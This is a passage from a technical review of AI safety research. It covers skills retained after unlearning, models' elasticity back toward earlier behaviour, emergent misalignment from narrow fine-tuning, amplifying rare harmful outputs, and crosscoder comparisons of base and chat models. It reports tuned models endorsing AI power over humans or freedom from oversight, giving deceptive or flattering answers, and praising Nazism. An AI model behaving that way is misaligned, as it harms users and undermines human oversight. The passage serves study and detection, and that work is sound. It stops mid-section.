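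Lee and colleagues trained the oracle and both students on the withheld material for 500 steps, testing them every five. The student that began as the reference model relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much faster than the randomly initialized student and the oracle, which relearned at about the same speed. The order was the same at all ten learning rates they tried, and when they picked the best rate for each model at every test. They show the gap only as curves, without a summary number. In the language setting, the 500 steps used less than 1% as much Korean text as the reference model's pretraining.

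### Why the random student matters

The random student did the same copying on the same Korean text but relearned slowly, so neither the copying nor the text can explain the other student's fast relearning. The two students differed only in their starting weights, so the advantage must come from those weights. This is strong evidence that two models can match in their outputs and still differ in latent capability.

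The random student and the oracle also provide a baseline for relearning speed. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, had already found that fine-tuning could recover at least 88% of the accuracy models had before unlearning. They objected to relearning time as a measure because the number of steps alone doesn't show whether a model kept a skill or learned it afresh. A comparison with models that never had the skill largely answers this objection. Deeb and Roger also point out that some methods deliberately make fine-tuning slower, so slow relearning is weaker evidence of a lost skill than fast relearning is of a retained one.

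The experiment gives less precise evidence about what the weights retained. Outputs can still differ slightly when the average divergence is near zero, and some of those differences might be traces of Korean. The reference model had also learned two languages before the copying began, and general features for handling a second language could speed up relearning. A third student, pretrained on English and Japanese and then matched to the oracle, would help separate the effect of these general features from that of knowledge of Korean.

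In the essay *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one of the paper's authors suggests that fine-tuning only has to reconnect a suppressed behaviour to structure that is still in the weights. The author has no formal argument for this, but another experiment in the paper supports it. Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with an ordinary unlearning method and then damaged the model's weights by a chosen amount:

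θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old weights to replace. They repaired each damaged model by training it to copy the suppressed one. They then scored how slowly each repaired model relearned, from 0 (as fast as the suppressed model) to 1 (as slowly as a model that never saw the data). The score rose with α, so replacing more of the old weights made relearning slower, even though every repaired model was trained to copy the same outputs.

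Copying a model's behavior into fresh weights does not always remove a skill. After one unlearning method, the teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% after another, and the first teacher's student relearned the skill more easily. A teacher's outputs can evidently pass on traces of a skill that they rarely show. The benefit was also less clear for an existing model, Gemma 2 2B. Lee and colleagues repaired it with 0.015% as much text as its pretraining had used, and other methods balanced resistance to relearning and general ability about as well.

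### Forward and inverse training

If old weights preserve abilities that the outputs no longer show, instruction tuning might also make it easy for a model to return to its earlier behaviour. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that it does, and calls this tendency elasticity. The paper won a best paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

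Elasticity has two parts. The first, resistance, is a tendency to keep the distribution learned in pretraining. To test it, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned a base model for one epoch and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's responses to a set of unseen prompts. In forward training, an earlier checkpoint learns to reproduce a later one's responses, and in inverse training a later checkpoint learns to reproduce an earlier one's. These are the training losses for Llama2-7B, where "3 → 1" means that checkpoint 3 trained on checkpoint 1's responses:

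| Fine-tuning data | 2 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.1589 | 0.2018 | 0.1953 | 0.2143 | 0.1666 | 0.2346 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.1909 | 0.2069 | 0.1719 | 0.1721 | 0.2011 | 0.2542 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.2730 | 0.2809 | 0.2654 | 0.2691 | 0.2845 | 0.2883 |

Inverse training had the lower loss in all 27 pairs across this model and two other Llama models, by 0.0002 to 0.096. Ji and colleagues conclude that inverse training is easier than forward training.

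However, the two losses in a pair are not directly comparable because they come from different texts. Cross-entropy loss is the entropy of the text plus the model's KL divergence from the source of that text. If checkpoint 1 writes more predictable responses than checkpoint 3, the student trained on checkpoint 1's responses will have a lower loss, even if both students copy their targets perfectly.

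The published losses allow a fairer comparison, because checkpoints 1 and 3 were both trained on checkpoint 2's responses. Training back from checkpoint 3 gave a lower loss than training forward from checkpoint 1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. But this may be because checkpoint 3 started closer to checkpoint 2, as fine-tuning often changes a model most at the beginning. Distance clearly matters in these results. When two checkpoints, both earlier or both later than the target, were trained on the same responses, the one further from the target had the higher loss in 15 of 18 cases.

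The original pairs differ in text and the fairer comparison differs in the distance between the weights, so neither holds both constant. A better test would choose starting points equally far from the target and measure how much of the divergence each removes. It should also include the base model as a target. All three checkpoints had already had some fine-tuning, so these results are about retracing the path of tuning, not returning to pretraining.

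### Rebound

The other part of elasticity is rebound, in which models tuned on more data revert faster. In one test, Ji and colleagues tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. They measured how often a classifier judged the models' own reviews to be positive. Models that had seen more positive reviews started with higher scores, fell faster after a few negative examples, then fell more slowly and ended lower. The same happened with safe and unsafe conversations, and rebound also appeared when the negative reviews came first.

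A model's score can fall faster just because tuning had raised it more. Suppose two models would score 50 without tuning, and tuning has raised one to 90 and the other to 70. If the same reverse training removes half of each model's gain, the first loses 20 points and the second loses 10. But the first would still be ahead, at 70 compared with 60, so the lower final scores that Ji and colleagues report are better evidence of rebound than the speed of the fall.

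Even that result doesn't show that the models were returning to their pretrained state, because training on negative reviews makes a model more likely to write them, whatever its history. Ji and colleagues found a stronger rebound in larger Qwen models and in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining, and they take this as evidence that models tend to return to their pretrained behavior. Springer and colleagues' noise test suggests another explanation for the TinyLlama result, which is that longer pretraining may make a model easier to disrupt. Random noise also did more damage after longer pretraining, even though it doesn't move a model towards any particular behavior.

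### The compression argument

Ji and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for elasticity, which, like EDL, treats a model's loss as a code length:

1. Treat the pretraining data D₁, the alignment data D₂ and some later fine-tuning data D₃ as one pool, which the model compresses as well as its size allows.
2. In the pool, each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so the probability of a response is p = (|D₁|p₁ + |D₂|p₂ + |D₃|p₃) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|).
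3. Let k = |D₁|/|D₂|, which is very large, and l = |D₃|/|D₂|, which is small.
4. Increase l slightly and work out how the compression rate γ of each older dataset changes.

The result is

dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl)

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". The compression of the alignment data changes about k times as much as that of the pretraining data. With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 100 million tokens of alignment data, k is 100,000. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

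The main problem is the first step, because models don't learn from all three datasets at once. If they did, alignment data with a hundred-thousandth of the weight of pretraining would hardly affect their behaviour. It has a large effect because it comes after pretraining, and the fine-tuning data, which comes later still, has the same advantage. The ratio k therefore can't directly measure how strongly pretraining pulls a model back.

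The direction of the change is also unclear. The theorem uses a normalised rate, defined as a constant minus γ, so a higher rate should mean better compression, but Ji and colleagues describe a higher rate as worse.

Further training can affect the two datasets in opposite directions. Suppose there are four possible responses, with probabilities of 1/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 3/8 in pretraining and 1/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 3/8 in the alignment data. Suppose we mix ten parts of pretraining data with one part of alignment data, then add one part of new data in which all four responses are equally likely. The average code length rises from 1.815 to 1.819 bits for a pretraining response but falls from 2.128 to 2.103 bits for an alignment response. The change is larger for the alignment data, as the theorem predicts, but it is an improvement, because the new data dilutes the pretraining data. Whether later training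 harms alignment therefore depends on what that training contains as well as on the ratio of volumes.

### Returning to what?

Some later work supports this last point. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, fine-tuned instruction-tuned models on 3,000 harmless examples at a time and varied only which examples they used. Examples that produced the largest gradients left Llama-3.1-8B closer to the pretrained model than examples that produced moderate gradients did (a KL divergence of 0.51 versus 0.68) and further from the original tuned model (0.14 versus 0.06). Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern. Each run used the same amount of data, so volume can't explain the difference.

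Bach and colleagues regard this as evidence of elasticity. But the examples with large gradients often had very short answers, which differ from a chat model's longer style. The models may just have learned to answer briefly, and brief answers may happen to be more typical of the pretrained model. In an analysis they call preliminary, Bach and colleagues checked whether these gradients pointed back towards the pretrained weights. They found only modest differences in the last layer and none in the middle layers.

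Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirm rebound but explain it differently. They tuned base models towards a behaviour and then away from it, and the models quickly returned to their starting score however long the first stage had lasted. In the simplest version of their theory, each response is a single token. If S is the probability of an aligned response, one training step changes it by

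ΔS = η · S(1 − S) · [Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)pᵢ − S · Σaᵢ² + (1 − S) · Σbᵢ²]

Here η is the learning rate and pᵢ is the share of response i in the new training data. For each response, aᵢ is the model's probability of giving it given that the response is aligned, and bᵢ is the same probability given that it is not aligned. The first sum is the effect of the new data, and the other two terms are the rebound. The sum Σaᵢ² is 1 if a model always refuses in the same words and 0.1 if it is equally likely to use any of ten refusals, so the push away from alignment is a tenth as strong in the second case.

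The formula has no term for pretraining, so if Σaᵢ² and Σbᵢ² are equal, the rebound terms push S towards one half whatever the pretrained model did. The theory does predict that narrow tuning data will make a behaviour less stable. Huang and colleagues tested this with four sets of safe responses to the same prompts, ranging from one fixed sentence to ten different writing styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models tuned on the narrower sets lost the behaviour faster, even when the second stage used ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. This fits the theory, but Huang and colleagues could not measure the two forces directly in models of this size.

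Huang and colleagues also ran a relearning test much like Lee and colleagues'. They trained models towards a behaviour and then back again, and chose checkpoints whose scores were within half a percentage point of the starting score for sentiment and safety. They then trained these checkpoints towards the behaviour again. Models whose first stage of training had been longer relearned faster, so the return to the starting score had not erased the earlier tuning. They argue that a pull towards pretraining alone can't explain this.

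These models' outputs differed even though their safety scores matched. In one run with Gemma-2-2B, the original model gave the safe responses from the first stage an average log-probability of −1.376 per token. The checkpoints that had returned to its safety score gave them an average of −1.152 when the first stage had lasted 128 steps and −1.041 when it had lasted 1,024. At −1.041, each token is about 40% more probable on average than in the original model. Anyone could have measured this difference without further training.

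The test also lacks an equivalent of the random student. A model with a longer first stage was trained on more film reviews, which could itself help it relearn to write positive ones, whatever the sentiment of the earlier reviews. A control model trained for just as long on reviews of mixed sentiment would show how much of the faster relearning came from the earlier training in positive sentiment.

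## How readily narrow fine-tuning makes a model misbehave

Further training can also change behaviour that does not appear in the training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe one such effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology, gave illegal advice and asserted that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The figure for a tuned GPT-4.1, a newer model, was about 50%.

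Training on secure code did not have the same effect, and neither did training a model to stop refusing harmful requests. The same insecure code also did not have this effect when the user in the training data had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content.

Two models may both answer such questions harmlessly, yet the same narrow fine-tuning could make one misbehave more than the other. This susceptibility is a latent disposition, so measuring it requires training the models further and then testing their behavior.

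### Eight models and thirteen datasets

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran this test on eight open instruction-tuned models with 4 to 70 billion weights. For their benchmark, EMERGE, they fine-tuned each model separately on 13 datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and wrong answers about law. They then used 3,202 test items to measure eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They didn't count items on the same subject as the training data, because a model that gives bad medical advice after being trained on it has not generalised.

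For each behaviour, the susceptibility score is

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour. The denominator is the headroom, or how far the rate could still rise. Gemma 4 31B, for example, already gave deceptive answers 70% of the time in the deception test, which puts pressure on the model to deny a fact. Its rate rose by 12.3 points, and its score was 0.425. Qwen3-8B's rate started lower and rose further, by 17.8 points, but its score was only 0.408. The correction can therefore change the order of two models.

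The overall score averages the behaviours and datasets. The table also shows one behaviour for which headroom hardly matters, which is endorsing AI power over humans or freedom from human oversight ("anti-human" answers):

| Model | Overall score | Anti-human answers before | Rise in anti-human answers | Change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.0% | 46.2 points | −6.7 points |
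| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.0% | 35.4 | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.0% | 23.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.1% | 24.1 | +1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.6% | 25.3 | −5.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.0% | 24.4 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.0% | 6.6 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0 | +0.2 |

Before fine-tuning, all eight models gave anti-human answers less than 1% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from those rates that fine-tuning would raise one model's rate by 46 percentage points and another's by none.

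### Disposition or lost ability?

A model may give a false answer because it has become less honest or less able. To tell these apart, EMERGE leaves out incoherent answers and tests each model on science questions, GSM8K and instruction following, both before and after fine-tuning. It flags a result as doubtful if capability falls by more than 5 points while misalignment rises. On average, Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B meet both conditions.

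For 12 of the 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained each model on the same prompts with good answers, as a control. The control models had an average score of −0.023, compared with 0.233 for the models trained on bad answers. The average change in capability differed by only 1.5 points between the two groups. So most of the shift came from the content of the answers rather than from fine-tuning in general.

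Ministral is a partial exception. Its score after training on secure code was 0.275, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code dataset is the only control that doesn't reuse the same prompts, so the cause is unclear. Some of Ministral's high overall score may come from general damage, but lost knowledge doesn't explain a 46-point rise in anti-human answers well.

The lowest scores are harder to interpret than the highest. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the LoRA adapter changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues report that the adapters converged in training, but suggest that they may have had less effect on this model. Their results on two of the datasets support this. One dataset directly teaches hallucination and the other flattery, both of which EMERGE measures. On subjects outside the training data, the scores for these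 behaviours were 0.000 and −0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, and 0.010 and 0.053 for Gemma 4 31B. For the other six models they ranged from 0.224 to 0.995. The check used few questions (23 and 71), but it suggests that the two apparently robust models had barely learned what the data taught. Changes transferred from a base model raised the same doubt.

Fine-tuned models with the same misalignment rate can also behave differently. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates on the original eight questions, the median gap on the behaviour where each pair differed most was 0.28, about four times what measurement noise would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, but it raised the discrimination score by 0.18.

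### Two models out of twelve

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, also found that insecure code rarely has the original effect on open models. They note that Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate of misaligned answers on 48 preregistered questions was only 6%. Their own test uses 240 neutral sentence openings, which base models can complete as easily as tuned ones. Another language model scores the completions from 0 to 10.

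They fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code. They then subtracted the insecure version's score from the secure version's, which excludes any harm that training on code does by itself. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed a significant difference with both random seeds. Three more models showed one with only one seed, so a single run could have misclassified them.

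A model's initial alignment did not predict this difference (the correlation was −0.15). Models that started with better scores did lose more when trained on insecure code, but Schreiber and Goldstein think such models may lose more from any fine-tuning.

In the affected runs, misalignment appeared after the models had learned most of the coding task. At the last checkpoint without a significant difference in misalignment, they had completed 93% of that learning on average. That point could still come early in training. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the most susceptible open model in the study, it was step 8 of 40, and an experimenter who stopped there would have classed the model as unaffected.

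Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that stopping training early usually prevents misalignment. OpenAI doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints for GPT-4o, so they instead cut its learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Betley and colleagues are more doubtful about early stopping. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, models fine-tuned on insecure code began to show more misalignment than those fine-tuned on secure code after about 40 steps, while performance on the coding task was still improving. Finding "no significant difference" is also weak evidence of safety, because a test with 720 completions per model can miss a small effect.

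Misalignment can start earlier with other datasets. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average after 38.6% of the task learning. Stopping training early enough to avoid this always lost more than a tenth of the task performance. Some of this misalignment is expected, since their test includes questions about harm and human safety, which are close to the subject of the training data.

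### Does size matter?

Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation between model size and misalignment of 0.67 after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0.90 after fine-tuning on medical advice. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between size and misalignment, and the scores in their table give a correlation of about −0.06.

The simplest explanation is that the two studies cover different model sizes. EMERGE covers models of up to 70 billion weights, while the consistent cases in Schreiber and Goldstein's study are all models with more than 200 billion. Among their eight models of 70 billion weights or fewer, the correlation for insecure code is about 0.5, which could easily be chance with so few models. Both findings could therefore be right if susceptibility rises only in very large models.

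But the evidence for such a rise comes from very few models. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o might account for the correlation, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Two of the four largest models are versions of DeepSeek-V3.1. Large models also differ from small ones in family, architecture and training recipe. The large open models in the study are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. EMERGE excludes models of this type.

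Comparing sizes within a family removes some of these differences. In EMERGE, Qwen3-8B scored slightly higher for misalignment than Qwen3-32B, and the two Gemma 3 models were effectively tied. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an earlier study that found the opposite in Qwen3 models fine-tuned on medical data. About 42% of the larger model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 9% of the smaller model's.

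The training settings may also matter. EMERGE uses one learning rate for every model, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein set it separately for each. If some models learn less than others at a fixed rate, this could hide a relation between model size and misbehavior or create a false one. It would be better to compare several sizes from one family, trained until all had learned the narrow task equally well.

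### The same post-training after different pretraining

Pretraining data can also affect how a model behaves after post-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data that included about 1% invented documents, in which an AI system faces a tempting choice and behaves well. They then gave the models descriptions of situations, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The base model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the base model trained with the invented documents.

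Both models then went through identical SFT and DPO. With a system prompt that described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, they chose the misaligned action 34% and 9% of the time. Tice and colleagues had written the invented documents around these test scenarios, which makes the gap look less impressive. But the base models still differed widely (40% and 6%) on 1,503 other questions without matching documents.

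The two post-trained models were close in capability, with the ordinary model averaging 0.49 over seven benchmarks and the one with the added documents 0.45. They tied at 0.62 on instruction following and scored 0.53 and 0.51 on MMLU, but 0.85 and 0.74 on easy science questions. They would therefore not count as matched under a strict margin. But a four-point difference in average capability seems unlikely to explain a 25-point difference in these choices.

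A third version was trained on extra documents about AI systems that behave badly. As a base model, it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time, more often than the ordinary one, but after post-training it behaved better than the ordinary one. Ranking the two base models would therefore have given the wrong order for the post-trained models.

Tice and colleagues also fine-tuned their post-trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Every version became misaligned, including the one with the best scores beforehand, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. Good behaviour before narrow fine-tuning and resistance to it are evidently separate properties. By contrast, after harmless further training on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the post-trained models behaved about as well as before, with no sign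 of the return to pretrained behaviour that Ji and colleagues call elasticity.

### Base and instruction-tuned versions

There is little direct evidence on whether instruction tuning makes a model more or less susceptible to misalignment from narrow fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and its Instruct version on the same insecure code. The base model answered every question with code, so they rewrote the questions as parts of a web application. In this format, the base model gave misaligned answers more often than the Instruct version. Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't depend on earlier post-training. The size of the gap is less certain, because code that opens a pop-up inviting users to join a cult is both insecure and misaligned, so it may reflect only the training on insecure code. The code format also made the Instruct version give misaligned answers more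 often than it did to the original questions.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results include three more pairs. These are the differences between the secure and insecure versions for each random seed, with higher numbers meaning more misalignment from insecure code:

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.34, 2.29 | 3.06, 4.42 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.34, 1.00 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 (one seed) | 0.22, 0.18 |

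The tuned version was more susceptible in DeepSeek, the base version was more susceptible in Qwen with one of the seeds, and neither Llama version showed a significant effect. The results differ across the four pairs, so they don't support a general rule.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) examined whether a narrowly tuned model goes wrong on the same questions as the original pretrained model. The two models' scores had an average correlation of about 0.3 on the larger question sets, so one model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the other's. Internal activations from before the narrow training, in either the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model, predicted 20–50% of the variation in later scores. These results help explain which questions are affected, but not whether the pretrained or the instruction-tuned model is more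 susceptible.

### Making rare behaviour frequent enough to count

In most of these experiments, every training example was bad. Real datasets are more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones, and the resulting misbehaviour may be too rare for an ordinary test to find. Model diff amplification, a method from Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), makes it more frequent by exaggerating the difference between two models. It works on logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities for the next token:

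logits_amplified = logits_after + α · (logits_after − logits_before)

Here "before" and "after" are the same model before and after the training, and α is a positive number that sets how much to exaggerate the change. The method multiplies each token's probability after training by (p_after / p_before)^α, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If training made a token ten times as likely, α = 0.3 roughly doubles its probability again before rescaling. The method repeats this for each token it generates, so small differences can build up over a whole answer.

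Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, tested the method on a version of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user complained about a husband and asked what to do, 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. Amplification with α = 0.3 raised the rate to 1 in 30. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

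The method can also give an early warning. OLMo 2 1B refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 attempts before RL and complied in 1 of 100 after it. When RL was 5% complete, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied in 1 of 25 attempts.

Goodfire warns that amplification detects behaviours but does not measure how common they are. The amplification strength, α, affects the rate, and too large a value makes the answers incoherent. The medical test also used a broad definition of harm. The published examples of harmful answers include both advice to get a gun and a suggestion to try befriending the husband before leaving. A tester who finds a behaviour this way would still need to check that the unamplified model shows it too, and that amplifying a model trained only on good advice in the same way does not produce it.

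## Comparing the internals of a base model and its chat version

Goodfire's amplification method works on a model's outputs. Model diffing instead compares the internal computations of two models. It doesn't require a separate test for each suspected difference, so it might find differences that nobody thought to look for.

### Activations at matching positions

A language model processes text in layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activations. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, has 26 layers, and each list contains 2,304 numbers. Researchers generally assume that a concept such as "the user is asking for something harmful" corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, and that a token's activations are roughly a sum of a few such directions.

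A chat version is an instruction-tuned model meant for conversation. Since its training starts from the base model's weights, both models split text into the same tokens and have the same layers. Directions in their internal states also tend to keep their meanings, as Du and colleagues found when they copied internal states from one version to the other. Researchers can run the same text through both models and compare their internal states at each token. But people can't interpret thousands of raw differences per token, so researchers need a way to turn them into a short list of concepts.

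### How a crosscoder works

One tool for this is the crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. Both models read the same text, and the experimenter records their activations at one layer, h_base and h_chat.
2. An encoder reads both lists and gives each feature in a shared dictionary a strength fⱼ. On any one token, most strengths are zero.
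3. Two decoders use the same strengths to rebuild the two lists. Feature j has a direction bⱼ in the base model and a direction cⱼ in the chat model.
4. Training reduces the squared error of both reconstructions, plus a penalty that keeps most features switched off.

Apart from a constant term in each, the reconstructions are

ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ · bⱼ and ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ · cⱼ

and the standard penalty, called L1, is

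λ · Σ fⱼ · (‖bⱼ‖ + ‖cⱼ‖)

where ‖·‖ is the length (norm) of a direction and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

If only the chat model uses a feature, bⱼ doesn't help to rebuild anything, and training should shrink it to zero. The relative norm difference measures this:

Δⱼ = ½ · [(‖cⱼ‖ − ‖bⱼ‖) / max(‖cⱼ‖, ‖bⱼ‖) + 1]

The relative norm difference is 0 if only the base model has the feature, 0.5 if the feature's directions in the two models are equally long, and 1 if only the chat model has it. Minder and colleagues call a feature chat-only if its value is above 0.9, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and base-only if it is below 0.1.

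### Shared features that look chat-only

A feature that only the chat model uses should have a base direction of length zero. The reverse doesn't follow, and Minder and colleagues identify two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared feature look chat-only.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has a length of 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, its strength is fixed at 1, and λ is 0.6. For a true length a, the crosscoder picks the length r that minimises

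(a − r)² + λr

The resulting length is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. This gives the chat direction a length of 0.7 and the base direction exactly 0. Δ is then 1, the value for a chat-only feature, although the base model has the concept at almost a third of its strength in the chat model.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. If the concept's vector has length 1 in both models, a single shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty (before multiplying by λ). A base-only feature and a chat-only feature together also add 2, so the penalty doesn't favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only features that point in exactly the same direction.

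Their check, latent scaling, tests whether a supposedly chat-only feature is also present in the base model's activations. For each feature, they find the multiplier β that makes β · fⱼ · cⱼ best fit a target in each model, then divide the base model's multiplier by the chat model's. The first target is the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, plus the feature's own contribution in the case of the chat model. For this target, a ratio above their limit of 0.2 indicates shrinkage, and the example above would have a ratio of 0.3. The second target is the reconstruction. Here a ratio above 0.5 suggests decoupling, where other features reconstruct the same concept in the base model.

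Minder and colleagues trained a standard crosscoder on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only features, and most failed the check.

The remedy is to train the crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps features switched off without penalising length. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the n × k strongest feature activations, with k = 100 here, and sets the rest to zero. A weak base direction can survive because nothing pushes it towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two separate features use two of the n × k activations where a shared feature uses one. The BatchTopK crosscoder had fewer features labelled chat-only, but most of those passed the check. Minder and colleagues saw similar effects in Llama 3 models.

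### What the chat-specific features do

Many of the remaining features are easy to interpret. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, such as how to build a bomb, but not to a remark about disliking French people. Another does the opposite. Others respond when the user states something false or asks about the model's own feelings.

To test whether such features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's activations at layer 13 and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. On 512 conversations, they measured the KL divergence between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Of the 3,176 most chat-specific features, adding the half ranked higher by Δ cut the divergence near the start of responses by 50%, while adding the other half cut it by 6%. With the standard crosscoder, the lower-ranked features reduced the divergence more,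 so its Δ was a poor guide to which features matter.

Even the full set of crosscoder features leaves much of the divergence between the two models unexplained. Replacing the base model's version of every feature with the chat model's removed 78% of the divergence near the start of responses and 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, swapping in the part of the chat activations that the crosscoder could not reconstruct removed slightly more of the divergence than the features did.

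The chat template also accounts for some of the result. Two-fifths of the chat-only features respond mainly to the template's markers. When Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else, the predictions matched the chat model's at least as closely as they did with the best half of the features. They suggest that the chat model may gather information about the request at the markers. But the markers would also be unfamiliar to most base models, so some "chat-specific" features may reflect knowledge of the format.

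A simpler tool than the crosscoder may capture more of the difference. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, point out that crosscoders favour shared features because one shared feature can reduce the error for both models. They trained a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary for a single list of numbers, on the chat activations minus the base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the divergence, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder.

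### Reading the subject of narrow fine-tuning

Comparing a model before and after narrow fine-tuning does not require a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through both versions of a model. They averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer, separately for each of the first five tokens. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, converts an average into the words it most resembles. It also adds the average to the tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated requests.

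The average difference between the two models' activations revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even on unrelated web texts. When researchers added this difference to a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, it answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a line about cat coffee. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words most associated with the difference included "stocks" and terms related to "invest", and risk-laden sales talk appeared in the model's answers.

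Minder, Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 33 narrowly tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They asked GPT-5 to work out what each had been trained on, and another model graded its answers from 1 to 5. GPT-5 identified at least the broad subject in 91% of cases when it had the lens results and could ask the models up to five questions, compared with 39% when it could ask 50 questions but had no lens results.

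The suspected cause is overfitting. If every training text is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing baking all the time, whatever it is reading. A test of this explanation replaced the tuned model's activations along the average difference with those from before tuning. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts became worse in all three models tested, and predictions of ordinary text improved in two.

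Adding ordinary pretraining text to the fine-tuning data weakens the signal. With 40,000 fine-tuning documents, adding 4,000 web texts weakened it substantially, and after adding 40,000, the GPT-5 investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad subject of the fine-tuning data. The added text also interfered with learning the intended false facts, most clearly in Llama 3.2 1B.

Ordinary chat tuning, which uses varied data, left little or no readable trace. Narrowly tuned models are therefore less useful as test cases, because a diffing method may succeed on them by finding an artefact that realistic post-training doesn't produce. The same concern applies to studies of how models trained only on bad advice represent misalignment internally.

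### Looking for small changes

Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes, because a rarely used feature does little to reduce the reconstruction error and loses its place to common shared features. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards rebuilding the difference between the two models:

L_Δ = ‖(h_after − h_before) − Σ fⱼ · (aⱼ − bⱼ)‖²

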